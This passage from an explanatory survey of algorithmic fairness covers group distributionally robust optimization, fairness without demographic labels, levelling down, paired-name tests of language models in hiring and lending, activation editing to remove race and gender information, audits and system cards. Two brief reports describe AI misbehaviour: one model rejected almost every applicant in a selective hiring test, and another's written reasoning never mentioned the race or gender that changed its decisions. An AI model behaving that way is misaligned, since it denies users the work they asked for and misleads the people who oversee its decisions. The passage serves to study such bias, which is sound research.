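The methods in this section work under specific assumptions about how the data went wrong, and developers rarely know which assumptions hold. Sharma and Deshpande acknowledge that the bias models they study are too simple to represent historical and social bias accurately. Even methods for the same problem can assume different kinds of bias. Under Jiang and Nachum's formula, someone who is certain to be qualified always receives the correct label, so their model of bias could not have produced the records in the main example. Their algorithm still finds the right answer there, but the theorem behind it does not apply. Blum and Stangl warn that the right form of reweighting depends on the exact type of bias. Training that protects the worst-off group does not avoid the problem, because it also measures errors by comparing predictions with the recorded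 labels.

Developers face the same difficulty when a law, such as the European Union's AI Act, requires them to examine their data for bias. Counting records by group and outcome cannot show whether the records are accurate. That requires outside evidence, though sometimes a small amount is enough. In the main example, a developer could pick ten of the 60 disputed applicants at random and assess them carefully. All ten will be qualified if the records are wrong, and none will be if the records are right.

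Such a check is feasible when the truth is recorded somewhere, as it was in the patients' laboratory results and diagnoses. It is much harder in lending, where a lender can learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid only by lending to some of them and accepting the losses.

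## Training for the worst-off group

A model trained on accurate records can still work poorly for some people. Training scores each prediction with a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and ordinarily minimizes the average loss. A group that supplies 10% of the records has only 10% of the weight in that average, so a speech recognizer can score well overall while it often mistranscribes people with a minority accent. A second family of methods changes what training minimizes and leaves the records alone.

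Suppose a developer can choose between two models for a population that is 90% majority and 10% minority.

| | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Average loss | Worst group's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Model 2 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Ordinary training picks Model 1 because its average is lower by 0.01. Model 2 cuts the worst loss by more than half.

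### The objective and the algorithm

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimizes the worst error over a set of plausible populations or groups instead of the average error. If L_g(θ) is the average loss of model θ on group g, the version for known groups looks for

min over θ of [ max over g of L_g(θ) ]

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) reach this formula in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by asking which model would do best if the mix of groups changed after training. The loss on any mix is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. The worst possible mix therefore consists entirely of the worst-off group, and a model with a low loss on that group has a low loss on every mix.

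Their algorithm adjusts the model and a set of group weights in turn:

1. Give each group a starting weight, such as its share of the data.
2. Compute each group's average loss under the current model.
3. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × its loss), where η is a chosen step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model slightly to reduce the weighted sum of the group losses.
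5. Repeat from step 2.

In the example, let q be the minority's weight. Model 1 has a weighted loss of 0.10 + 0.50q and Model 2 has 0.15 + 0.10q, so Model 2 has the lower loss once q exceeds 12.5%. The minority starts at 10%. With η = 1, the first round multiplies its weight by 1.82 and the majority's by 1.11. After rescaling, the minority has 15.5% of the weight and training switches to Model 2. A real program gradually adjusts one model instead of choosing between two finished ones. It settles when the groups' losses are equal or when no further change would lower the minority's loss.

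*Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka, 2022) treats training for the worst-off group as a game in which one player picks the model to lower the weighted loss and the other picks the group weights to raise it. In the same number of steps, its algorithms get closer to the solution than earlier ones by a factor of about the square root of the number of groups. It also proves that, for simple (convex) losses, no algorithm can improve on the paper's best guarantee by more than a constant factor.

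A developer could instead fix the weights in advance, for example by weighting each group in inverse proportion to its size. That works if all groups are equally hard to predict. Sagawa and colleagues tried it on a task in which a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, where the small groups were sentence pairs with misleading words such as "never". Accuracy on the worst group was 64.8% with fixed weights, 66.4% with ordinary training, and 77.7% with adaptive weights.

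### Why large models need regularization

Minimizing the worst group's loss has no effect on a model that fits its training data perfectly, as large neural networks often do. If the loss is close to zero on every training record, it is close to zero for the worst group too, and the algorithm has nothing to improve. The model may still fail on new people from a small group, because it memorized that group's few examples without learning a general pattern.

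Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated this by training a model to tell blond hair from dark in 162,770 photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the photographs showed blond men, so a model could do well on average by using gender as a clue to hair color. They then limited how closely the model could fit the data, which is called regularization, either by making the penalty on large parameters 1,000 times as strong as usual or by stopping training early.

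| Accuracy on new photographs | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularization alone lowered accuracy for the worst-off group. Once the model could no longer fit every photograph, ordinary training concentrated the errors on the rare ones. Group DRO spread the errors more evenly, but lowered average accuracy by two or three points.

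Models still do worse on small groups in new data than in training data. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss when comparing groups, where n is the group's size and C is a constant the developer picks. This adds ten times as much to the loss of a group of 100 as to that of a group of 10,000. On a set of bird photographs whose smallest group had 56 examples, the change raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

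*Contextures* (2025) also concludes that reweighting and DRO may produce models too similar to ordinary ones unless the developer adds strong regularization, stops training early or changes the loss function. The problem is especially serious in medicine. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) applies group DRO to chest scans, with groups defined by gender and diagnosis. One group, women with squamous cell carcinoma, has only five training scans, so its average training loss is a poor estimate of the loss on new patients.

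*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) addresses that error. For each training record, the algorithm searches for a nearby variant on which the model does worse, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. It computes each group's loss on these variants, then updates the weights and the model as before. This requires an extra search for every record in every round.

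Group DRO takes more computing than ordinary training. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared it with a method that takes less computing and adjusts only a model's last layer, using a small subset of the data. Group DRO generally produced larger improvements, and they were more consistent across datasets. In one test, nearly all the minority examples had been misclassified, and group DRO got about half of them right.

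### When nobody recorded the groups

The group algorithm requires a group label for each training record. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) explains that developers often lack this information because privacy and data protection laws restrict its collection and some people decline to give it. Developers can guess a person's group from geography or behavior, but the guesses add errors.

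Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, showed that a developer can protect groups without identifying them, given only a lower bound α on the smallest group's share of the population. Their method minimizes the worst loss over every population within a certain distance of the data. (The distance is the chi-square divergence, which grows as some people count for more than their share and others for less.) The radius is

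r = (1/α − 1)²

A set this wide includes a population made up entirely of the smallest group, so the worst loss over the set is at least as high as that group's loss, and reducing the worst loss limits how high the group's loss can be. The radius is 81 for a group that makes up 10% of the population and 9,801 for one that makes up 1%. Protecting a smaller group therefore requires training to allow for more improbable populations.

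In practice the program picks a cut-off, ignores every record whose loss is below it, and minimizes the average of the squared excess above it. If the cut-off in the example is 0.20 and everyone in a group has the same loss, Model 1 scores 10% × 0.40² = 0.016 and Model 2 scores 10% × 0.05² = 0.00025. Training therefore picks Model 2 without any record of who belongs to the minority.

*Alpha and Prejudice* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler bound, the average loss of the worst-predicted α share of records. No group of that size or larger can have a higher average loss. The paper also explains how a developer could estimate α without learning anyone's group. Each person is asked whether they belong to the group and flips a coin before answering. On tails, they answer truthfully. On heads, they flip again and answer "yes" or "no" according to the second coin. If 30% of all answers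 are "yes", the estimated true share is 2 × 0.30 − 0.50 = 10%, but no single answer reveals whether that person belongs to the group.

*Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tries to do without α as well. Its method pushes all training losses toward the same value while aiming to preserve overall performance. This made models much fairer when they predicted a quantity, but usually not when they sorted people into classes, which is what most lending and hiring models do.

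The protection is loose when losses vary more within groups than between them. Training may then concentrate on the few badly predicted members of a group the model otherwise predicts well. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) adds that the set of populations includes many distortions unrelated to demographics, which can determine the worst case, so the bound may reveal little about fairness. Hashimoto and colleagues call their method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the people it protects may not be the groups who have suffered discrimination.

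### Users who leave

Hashimoto and colleagues considered a different use, in services such as speech recognition, which developers retrain on their users' data. Users who get bad results tend to leave, so the next model has less data from their group and serves its remaining members worse.

Suppose the loss is an error rate, the share of each group that leaves equals that group's error rate, and nobody new joins. If there are 900 majority and 100 minority users, 810 majority and 40 minority users stay under Model 1, so the minority falls from 10% of users to 4.7% in one round. Under Model 2, 765 and 75 stay, and the minority falls to 8.9%.

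Ordinary training can cause a group to lose users even when the groups start out equal. In a simulation with two groups of 1,000 users and similar accuracy for both, ordinary training increasingly favored whichever group was slightly larger by chance. After about 500 rounds, hardly any users from the other group remained. With distributionally robust optimization (DRO), accuracy for the smaller group stayed near 80%.

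Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the idea on people. They trained text-completion systems on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and standard American English, and paid 1,000 online workers to retype tweets with them. The workers rated the systems and said whether they would keep using them. In projections from those answers, DRO raised the median satisfaction of the African-American English group from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%. Results for the other group fell slightly. The researchers simulated the departures because a live experiment would have cost too much, and they assigned each worker a dialect whether or not the worker spoke it.

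### Outliers and wrong records

A method that focuses on high losses also focuses on records that a good model should not fit. Suppose that 1,000 records include 100 from the minority, each with a loss of 0.25, and five that a clerk garbled, each with a loss of 5. If training squares the amount by which each loss exceeds a cut-off of 0.20 and minimizes the total, the five garbled records add about 115 to that total and the 100 minority records add 0.25.

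Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether one method could both protect unknown groups and resist such outliers. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, found that DRO performed poorly and unstably on large real datasets, and traced much of the trouble to outliers. They improved both performance and stability by leaving likely outliers out of the calculation. But the developer has to decide how many records to treat as outliers, and people in a badly served minority also have high losses, so the method may exclude them too. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) still describes basic DRO as inherently vulnerable to outliers. Group DRO has a similar problem if a few of its groups are anomalous, for instance because a program generated them. In that case, Soma and colleagues suggest averaging the losses of several of the worst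 groups.

Random labeling errors may do less damage than this suggests. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) randomly changed 10% and then 20% of the labels in a standard image dataset. Giving extra weight to high-loss examples still worked better than giving it to random ones. According to the paper, this is because a mislabeled example's loss is erratic during training, whereas examples from a neglected group have consistently high losses.

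By the same reasoning, systematic mistakes are dangerous, because a biased record-keeper makes consistent errors. In the earlier example of groups A and B, the records wrongly list 60 of B's 200 applicants as unqualified, leaving 40 listed as qualified. Accepting exactly the people who are truly qualified gives a recorded error rate of zero in A and 30% in B, while rejecting everyone in B lowers B's rate to 20% and leaves A's at zero. Group DRO therefore rejects everyone in B, because B is the worst-off group in the records and reproducing the bias against it lowers its recorded loss. An equal opportunity constraint recovered the correct rule from the same records.

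*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) handles wrong labels by using a small set of records with trustworthy labels and known groups to decide how much weight to give the rest. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly with up to 40% of labels corrupted, and mislabeled minority records got weights close to zero. The method in Cao and Li's *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) needs no trusted data and has a proven guarantee under any pattern of label corruption. But the proof covers only a single artificial neuron, and it compares the result with the best fit to the corrupted labels, so it offers no protection against a bias that the labels share.

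### The levelling-down objection

A developer can equalize a rate across groups by making one group worse off. Suppose a screening model finds 90% of cancers in one group and 60% in another, and nothing can raise the 60%. The model would satisfy equal opportunity if it were changed to find only 60% in the first group too. Thirty more of every 100 cancer patients in that group would go undetected, and nobody in the second group would benefit.

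In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue that this levelling down is common. Researchers usually define fairness as a smaller gap between groups with the least possible loss of accuracy, and that definition does not distinguish between helping one group and harming another. They concede that equality might sometimes justify levelling down, but argue that developers would then have to measure and report who lost what, which developers rarely do.

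Worst-group training seems to solve this problem, because raising the majority's loss never lowers the minority's loss by itself. Two more models show how much of the problem it solves.

| | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Average loss | Worst group's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Model 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Model 4 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

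Model 3 is a levelled-down version of Model 2, with the same loss for the worst-off group. The algorithm can even move from Model 2 to Model 3. If the minority's loss cannot fall below 0.25, the algorithm keeps increasing the minority's weight until the majority's loss has almost no effect on training. The majority's loss can then rise until it too reaches 0.25. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) avoids this by first discarding every model that a developer could improve for one group without making another worse off, including Model 3.

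The objective prefers Model 4 to Model 2, although the minority gains 0.01 and the majority, which is nine times as large, loses 0.09. This is not levelling down, because somebody benefits, but many people would think the majority's loss too large for the minority's gain. The rule resembles the philosopher John Rawls's principle that a just society does the best it can for its worst-off group. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their method is open to the same criticisms as Rawls's principle, including the charge of extreme risk aversion, and do not try to settle them.

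The answer also depends on whether the loss measures the harm that matters. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) points out that worst-group training counts inaccuracy as the only harm, although a group may suffer more from a low detection rate or a low selection rate. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients in the worst-off group have cancer. One model finds 10 of them and raises 20 false alarms, for 30 errors. Another finds 16 and raises 60 false alarms, for 64 errors. Training that minimizes the worst group's error rate picks the first model, which misses half the cancers. If the developer counts each missed cancer as ten errors, the totals become 120 and 100, and training picks the second model.

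Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell would state the requirement directly as a minimum rate for every group, such as finding at least 80% of cancers. A developer can meet a minimum only by improving the groups below it, and has no reason to lower the others. Overall accuracy falls, here with 34 more errors per 1,000 patients, and 40 more healthy people are sent for follow-up tests, some of which carry medical risks. In total, the second model sends 76 patients for follow-up, compared with 30 for the first. If the clinic has no spare capacity, the extra 46 appointments have to come from patients in other groups, whatever objective the developer used in training.

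## Reducing discrimination in language models

Developers train a language model, such as GPT or Claude, to predict the next word in a large collection of text. They then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, a step called instruction tuning. The finished model can write a fairy tale, summarize a contract or screen job applicants.

The methods in the previous sections require data that records a group and an outcome for each case, and the text used to train language models lacks these labels. An equal opportunity constraint compares approval rates among qualified people, but a novel or a forum post has no applicants, and the only label in the data is the next word. Group DRO requires a group label for each record, and most sentences do not belong to a group.

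A language model also has no single outcome to equalize. The developer of a credit model can pick a test and a threshold because the model makes one kind of decision, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot do this for uses it does not know about. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) therefore advises against prescribing a fixed result for general-purpose models, such as selection rates within 80% of each other. It instead recommends disclosing information about a system's context and supply chain, and evaluating the system under different designs and inputs, so that people who know the setting can act on the results.

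### The paired-prompt test

Researchers usually look for discrimination in a language model by giving it the same case twice with a different name. Economists developed the method to study human employers. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with typically white names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. For a language model, the test works as follows:

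1. Take a résumé, loan application or other case.
2. Make two copies that differ only in the person's name or stated group.
3. Give each copy to the model in a separate conversation, with the same instructions, and ask for a yes or a no.
4. Repeat this for many cases.
5. Subtract one group's selection rate from the other's.

Suppose that a model screens 1,000 pairs of résumés with these results:

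| | Black-named copy accepted | Black-named copy rejected |
|---|---|---|
| White-named copy accepted | 400 | 50 |
| White-named copy rejected | 30 | 520 |

The model accepts 450 white-named copies and 430 Black-named ones, so the gap is 45% − 43% = 2 percentage points in favor of white candidates. Only the pairs with different answers contribute to the gap, which is also (50 − 30)/1,000. McNemar's test uses the same two counts to check whether the gap could be due to chance:

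(|50 − 30| − 1)² / (50 + 30) = 4.5

If names made no systematic difference, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time, so this gap is probably real.

A small gap can hide a larger effect. The name changed the decision in 80 pairs, or 8% of them. If those 80 had split evenly, the gap would have been zero, but 80 decisions would still have depended on a name.

The paired test does not need a record of who was truly qualified, so biased labels cannot distort its results. But it detects only unequal treatment of otherwise identical cases. A model that rejects everyone with a career break gives both copies the same answer and passes, even if that rule excludes far more women than men.

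### Realistic hiring prompts

Two studies from 2023 found that a simple instruction not to discriminate nearly eliminated the gaps in paired tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed this and then made the prompts more like those of a real employer. They added the name and location of a company (Meta, General Motors or Palantir) and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some prompts they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles.

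The added details created gaps of up to 12 points in interview rates. In every case, the gaps favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men. One open model, Mistral Small 24B, went from a gap of 2 points to 11 points in favor of Black candidates. Results for three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) depended on small changes to the prompt:

| Prompt, always with an anti-bias instruction | Gap in favor of Black candidates |
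|---|---|
| Yes or no answer, no company details | Near zero |
| Yes or no answer, Meta's details | 6 to 9 points |
| Reasoning before the answer, Meta's details | None measurable |
| Reasoning before the answer, Meta's details, top 10% only | The gap returns |

(In the last test, Karvonen and Marks replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the newer model rejected almost everyone.)

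One possible cause was the language about diversity on Meta's careers page. The researchers deleted it, and gaps of similar size remained.

An employer that reviewed only the models' explanations would not have found the problem either. Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's race or gender, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Removing names from résumés does not stop language models from discriminating. Karvonen and Marks added membership in an alumni network to anonymous résumés, from either a historically Black institution (Howard University or Morehouse College) or a predominantly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favored candidates from the Black institutions. A college can also signal prestige or region, so this result alone does not prove that the models were responding to race.

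### Editing the model's activations

Each layer of a language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Researchers have found that a concept often corresponds to a direction in this space, so that a text's position along the direction shows how strongly it expresses the concept. Karvonen and Marks used this to remove information about race and gender while the model runs, without retraining it. At each layer, their method works as follows:

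1. Give the model many short, artificial cases that differ in the race of the person described, and average the activations for each race.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, and scale the whole list to length 1. This gives the race direction, u.
3. Measure each average's position along u and take the midpoint, b.
4. When the model reads a new text, replace each activation v with v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u, where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u.
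5. Do the same for gender.

For example, suppose the average position along the race direction is 10 for texts with white names and 4 for texts with Black names. The midpoint is 7, so the edit moves a résumé at 9 and a résumé at 5 both to 7. The rest of each activation does not change.

The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most tests and to at most 2.5 points in the rest. It also worked on the résumés with college affiliations, even though the researchers had computed the directions from other texts that stated race openly or signaled it through names. This is their best evidence that the models had inferred race from the colleges. In settings that had shown no bias, the edit changed the share of candidates accepted by at most 1.8 points.

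The cost varied between models. The table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | MMLU before the edit | MMLU after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

A simpler edit, which sets the position along each direction to zero instead of the midpoint, damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

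Karvonen and Marks tested the edit only on open models, because it requires access to a model's internals. An employer that uses a commercial model over the internet cannot apply it, though the model's developer could. The tests also compared only two races and two genders, and the prompts generally lacked a detailed job description.

A model can pass the paired test and still carry information about race internally. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave the open model Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in a typically Black or white name. They found no gap in approvals, but the difference between the two sets of activations grew steadily from layer to layer, almost to the end of the model. Amplifying this difference in the middle layers could reverse nearly all decisions. The effect was strong in one direction and weak in the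 other, and the opposite was true in another model, Qwen2.5.

They conclude that instruction tuning suppresses bias without removing it, and they show that adjusting fewer than 6,000 parameters in one layer can undo the suppression and make the model consistently biased. But the amplification was 5 to 40 times the average difference between the groups, far more than a name produces in ordinary use. A model also needs information about race to answer some questions correctly, so containing that information is not in itself a fault.

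### When equal treatment is an error

The paired test counts any difference between groups as bias. That is reasonable for loans and job applications, but not for every question. American law, for example, requires men but not women to register for the military draft. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) collects cases in which models wrongly treated groups alike. Google's Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis, and Anthropic's Claude answered that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women.

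Wang and colleagues use the term "difference awareness" for the ability to recognize such differences. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring differences between groups. They then wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of each set and treats them alike in the other half.

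Four of the sets are descriptive, meaning they ask about facts. One question concerns a shop that bans employees from wearing headwear. The shop may refuse to let an applicant wear a baseball cap, but federal law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for religious practice, such as wearing a hijab. The other four sets are normative, meaning the right answer depends on values. One question asks whether a Lakota tribal member or a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

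Each set produces two scores. DiffAware is the share of questions that call for a distinction on which the model picks the right group. CtxtAware starts from those correct answers, adds every case in which the model distinguished between groups that it should have treated alike, and reports the correct answers as a share of the total. Suppose that a model picks the right group on 600 of the first 1,000 questions and wrongly distinguishes between groups on 200 of the other 1,000. Then

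DiffAware = 600/1,000 = 60%

CtxtAware = 600/(600 + 200) = 75%

A model that always treats the groups alike answers the second half perfectly but has a DiffAware score of zero.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 95% on two popular fairness tests but rarely reached 75% on the new ones. Models with more general knowledge had higher CtxtAware scores but no better DiffAware scores. Instructions to avoid bias lowered DiffAware in nearly every set. For instance, a model that had correctly said women are overrepresented in an occupation could switch to saying that neither sex is. Instructions to pay more attention to group differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware, because the models also began to distinguish between groups when they should not.

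Penalizing a model whenever its answer changes with a person's group would help with job applications but would also teach the model to give wrong answers about the military draft. Developers therefore need training examples in which the group should affect the answer and examples in which it should not, along with a way for the model to tell them apart. For factual questions, Wang and colleagues suggest letting the model look up documents. The same problem limits editing a model's activations to remove information about race. A hiring tool does not need that information, but a general chatbot needs some concept of race to answer questions about civil rights law.

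The normative sets are open to dispute. In one of them, the correct answer to a question about management analysts calls for a greater effort to increase the representation of Black Americans. Someone who opposes affirmative action would mark that answer wrong. Wang and colleagues accept that users may reject some of their values, so they advise choosing the relevant sets instead of averaging all eight. A developer that trains on such questions has to decide which values to adopt and defend the choice.

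### Audits in 2026

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the paired test on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of profiles for real entry-level job postings, with no anti-bias instruction, and asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. The gender comparison used 13 of the models and twice as many pairs. The table shows five of the models.

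| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.12 points, favors white candidates | 1.92 points, favors men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | 5.80 points, favors women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 points, favors Black candidates | 2.12 points, favors women |
| Gemma-4 31B | 0.67 points, favors Black candidates | 0.18 points, favors women |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | Not significant | Not significant |

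None of the 13 models released after 2023 significantly favored white or male candidates. Nine favored Black candidates, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, though the two smallest gaps could be due to chance after accounting for the number of tests. For comparison, a large field experiment found that human recruiters at 108 big American companies favored white candidates by 1.6 points.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' instruction tuning first overcorrected the bias in the training text and later moved toward neutrality. They did not test this explanation, and their claim of a reversal is based on a single model from 2023. They turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, and their prompts did not describe a company's culture or ask the models to be selective. Karvonen and Marks found much larger gaps after adding such details, so an employer's prompt might produce different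 results.

A model can again have a small gap even when names affect many of its decisions. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest race gap, 3.01 points in favor of Black candidates, but the name changed its decision in 15% of pairs (3,643). About 40% of those changes favored the white candidate.

An audit of mortgage decisions found bias in the opposite direction. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real applications from neighborhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They copied each application, moving the applicant to a mostly white neighborhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. The prompt stated the minority share of the neighborhood's population but not the applicant's race.

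Three of the four small open models denied the applications from minority neighborhoods more often. For Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the copies. The table shows the average gap in percentage points. In every cell with a measurable gap, the model denied more applications from minority neighborhoods.

| Model | No anti-bias instruction | Told to ignore the neighborhood | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
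|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | Near zero | 1.8 |

No instruction worked for all the models, and a general instruction to be fair and obey credit law raised Qwen's gap to 6.8 points.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared the reasons the models gave when they denied both versions of an application. Mistral-7B made almost the same decisions for the two neighborhoods, but it gave more reasons for denying applicants from minority neighborhoods. For Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, it cited the vague category "Other" in 51.3% of these denials, compared with 7.7% for the copies. Llama-Open-Finance-8B cited credit history more often in minority neighborhoods, although the prompt contained no credit information. US credit rules require lenders to give specific reasons for a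 denial, and an applicant cannot correct or dispute a reason like "Other".

The size of these gaps may not carry over to real lenders. The prompts omitted credit scores and savings, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighborhood. The researchers also did not use each model's own chat format, which could have weakened the anti-bias instructions. Lenders are also more likely to use larger models, and a person may review the decisions.

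The audits show that a model's bias can differ from one test to another. Llama-3.1-8B favored Black candidates in the hiring audit and disadvantaged minority neighborhoods in the mortgage audit. It was also one of the models on which Tripathy and Buckmann repeated their mortgage test, in which changing the name made no difference to approvals. A developer who ran only one of these tests could conclude that the model favors minorities, disadvantages them or treats everyone alike.

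### What system cards report

Developers publish a system card with each major model that describes its abilities and safety test results. The card for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI published in 2026, measures bias with a single test of how the model treats its users. In each conversation, the user gives a name that is more common among men or among women and then makes a request, such as for a fairy tale. GPT-4o compares the answers and rates any harmful stereotypes. OpenAI found that GPT-4o's ratings were consistent with those of people.

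OpenAI's test uses over 600 prompts that had produced a lot of bias in an earlier model. OpenAI chose them to be about ten times as difficult as ordinary requests, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the bias in normal use. The test checks for bias between male and female names but not for racial bias, and it does not ask the model to choose between applicants.

Anthropic divides the bias section of a 2026 system card into political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it lacks information. In one question, a man with a briefcase and a man in a wheelchair enter a lawyer's office, and the model has to say who could not understand the discussion. The right answer is that there is not enough information. In late 2024, GPT-4o scored almost perfectly on BBQ and one other test, but Karvonen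 and Marks found gaps of several points in its hiring decisions.

Political even-handedness falls outside Title VII, which does not make political opinion a protected attribute. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test of whether a model treats opposing views with equal depth and quality. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% on this test, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Developers have a commercial reason to care about these scores, because the Trump administration has set neutrality rules for the models that federal agencies buy.

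None of these tests measures a gap in selection rates for jobs or loans. A developer could add one that does with little computation, since Gao and colleagues' race audit needed only 48,048 one-word answers per model. The developer would still have to choose a prompt, and the result may not hold for other prompts. An employer or software vendor that writes its own screening prompt can run the paired test on that prompt before using it, and the employer and vendor share responsibility for the result.

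## Searching for a less discriminatory model

American discrimination law can hold a firm liable for using a model when another would have served the same purpose with a smaller disparity between groups. A firm that never tried any of the training methods in the previous sections may therefore have to explain why. The rule dates from the era of written tests, but it matters more for machine learning because a developer can train thousands of models for one task and compare them.

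### Many models with the same accuracy

Usually many models predict default about equally well but make their mistakes on different people, which researchers call model multiplicity. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) therefore reject the assumption a bank may make that one model is best and any change made for fairness reduces accuracy.

Suppose that 20 people apply for loans, ten from each of two groups, and that five in each group would repay. Two models each make four mistakes:

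| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group a: good borrowers refused, bad borrowers approved | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Group b: good borrowers refused, bad borrowers approved | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Approved from group a | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Approved from group b | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Accuracy counts the mistakes without regard to who bears them, so the two models tie.

This variety comes from ordinary development choices, such as which features to include, how to fill in missing values and what type of model to train. Training also has random elements, such as the order in which the program reads the records, so running the same procedure twice can produce models with different disparities. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) calls the collection of all near-optimal models the Rashomon set, after a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

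A developer is unlikely to find the fairest of these models by chance. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) found that models drawn at random from the Rashomon set were much less fair than the fairest model in it.

### The three-step test

Disparate impact cases follow the same outline in employment, credit and housing:

1. The plaintiff shows that a neutral practice, such as a scoring model, harms a protected group more than others.
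2. The defendant shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need. A lender might show that its model predicts default.
3. The plaintiff can still win by pointing to an alternative that would meet the same need with a smaller disparity. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) adds that the defendant must have been able to find it without undue hardship.

When the alternative is another model, lawyers and computer scientists call it a less discriminatory algorithm.

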